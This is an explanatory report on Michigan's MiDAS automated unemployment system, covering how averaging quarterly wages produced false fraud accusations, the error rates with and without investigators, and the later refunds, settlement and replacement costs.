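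Steve Gray, a law professor who later led the agency until 2020, told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators. *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency modernizes claims and tax processing*, a case study of the work of the vendor, Fast Enterprises, also mentions a smaller workforce and reports a 105 percent rise in "non-monetary determinations", decisions about matters other than a claimant's past earnings. Some of the staff cuts may have had other causes, so it is hard to tell how many jobs MiDAS replaced.

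Many false findings came from the way the agency used wage records. For example, a cook might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose her job and claim benefits for the other eight. Her employer reports only the quarterly total. When the agency spreads that over 13 weeks, she appears to have earned $500 a week, including in all eight weeks when she claimed benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake with annual income. In Michigan, the mistake led to an accusation of fraud and a penalty on top of the supposed debt.

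Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that an audit found that in 2014 the agency did not properly notify the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. The agency took money from their wages and tax refunds. Carr adds that some people lost their homes or went bankrupt.

In a decision of 29 April 2014, quoted by Government Technology, an administrative law judge blamed a fraud finding on "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". The agency kept issuing automated findings for more than 15 months, until 7 August 2015. The errors also brought in money. The state's fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the budget, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Managers who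 looked only at the system's finances would have had little reason to suspect a fault.

### Error rates with and without an investigator

The often-cited figure that 93 percent of the fully automated findings were wrong comes from an early review of only some cases. It is often compared with 44 percent for findings that involved a person. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final results for people who had not appealed.

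| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

The better comparison is therefore between 85 and 44 percent. The agency's director, Dale (2023), still used the higher figure six years after the review. Kawakami and colleagues write that the system affected hundreds of thousands of people, whereas the state's review counted 49,910. Charette writes in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that more than 34,000 people were wrongly accused. The agency reversed about that many automated findings, but one person could have several.

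In most reversals, the agency concluded that people had received benefits to which they were not entitled but had not intended to commit fraud. It had wrongly accused them of dishonesty, but a reversal did not always mean that the agency owed the person money. The 85 percent therefore does not measure how often MiDAS miscalculated a benefit.

The gap between 85 and 44 percent doesn't prove that investigators halved the errors either, because the agency did not send them cases at random, and the cases they received may have contained stronger evidence. Even with an investigator involved, more than four in ten findings failed the later review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain why. Among cases with some staff involvement, 72 percent of reversals involved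 wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. An investigator who accepted the average as evidence would have repeated the computer's mistake even after a long review.

In February 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a federal lawsuit over its procedures. According to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency agreed to obtain wage records it could match to particular weeks, send findings by post as well as email, and delay collection while an appeal was pending. Trained staff had been reviewing all potential fraud cases since August 2015.

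### The savings and the bill

Michigan does not appear to have published a total for the savings it expected from MiDAS. State officials said in 2015 that the system was saving money, and the vendor's case study credits it with an extra $9 million in federal funding. The main costs are better documented than the savings.

| Cost | Amount | How far it reflects poor preparation |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS itself | $47 million by the 2016 audit, $60.8 million in a later one | Little, since the old mainframe needed replacing |
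| Refunds after the review | $20.8 million | Directly, though the state was returning money it should not have taken |
| Settlement with accused claimants | $20 million | Directly |
| Replacement system | About $78 million over ten years | Partly |

The $60.8 million figure comes from the state's auditor general, as reported by McClallen in The Michigan Star, and the $78 million figure comes from Michigan Business Network. When the court approved the $20 million settlement in January 2024, Dale said the lawsuit had shown the limitations of the existing computer system. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) also quotes her as expecting the new system to be fully working in 2025. The state would probably have needed to update its software eventually, so only part of the $78 million is a cost of skipping preparation.

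The settlement alone cost more than twice the extra federal funding. The settlement and refunds together cost $40.8 million, not counting legal costs and the staff time spent reviewing old cases. That total also leaves out most of the harm to claimants. About 3,000 people shared the settlement, an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. In the interim review, the agency owed refunds in only 13 percent of the reversed cases. In the rest, it often owed nothing because it had never collected the penalty. Someone who had spent two years under an accusation of fraud might therefore have received no refund.

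Checking the findings first would probably have cost much less. If an official had spent an hour on each of the 62,784 findings, the work would have taken about 39 staff-years and, at an assumed $50 an hour, cost $3.1 million. The agency later had to examine all of these cases anyway. An earlier check would have worked only if officials had known that a quarterly average could not prove weekly earnings, and had been free to drop the accusation. They would also have had to ask the claimant or employer for more information when the records were unclear, a step the agency added in August 2015.
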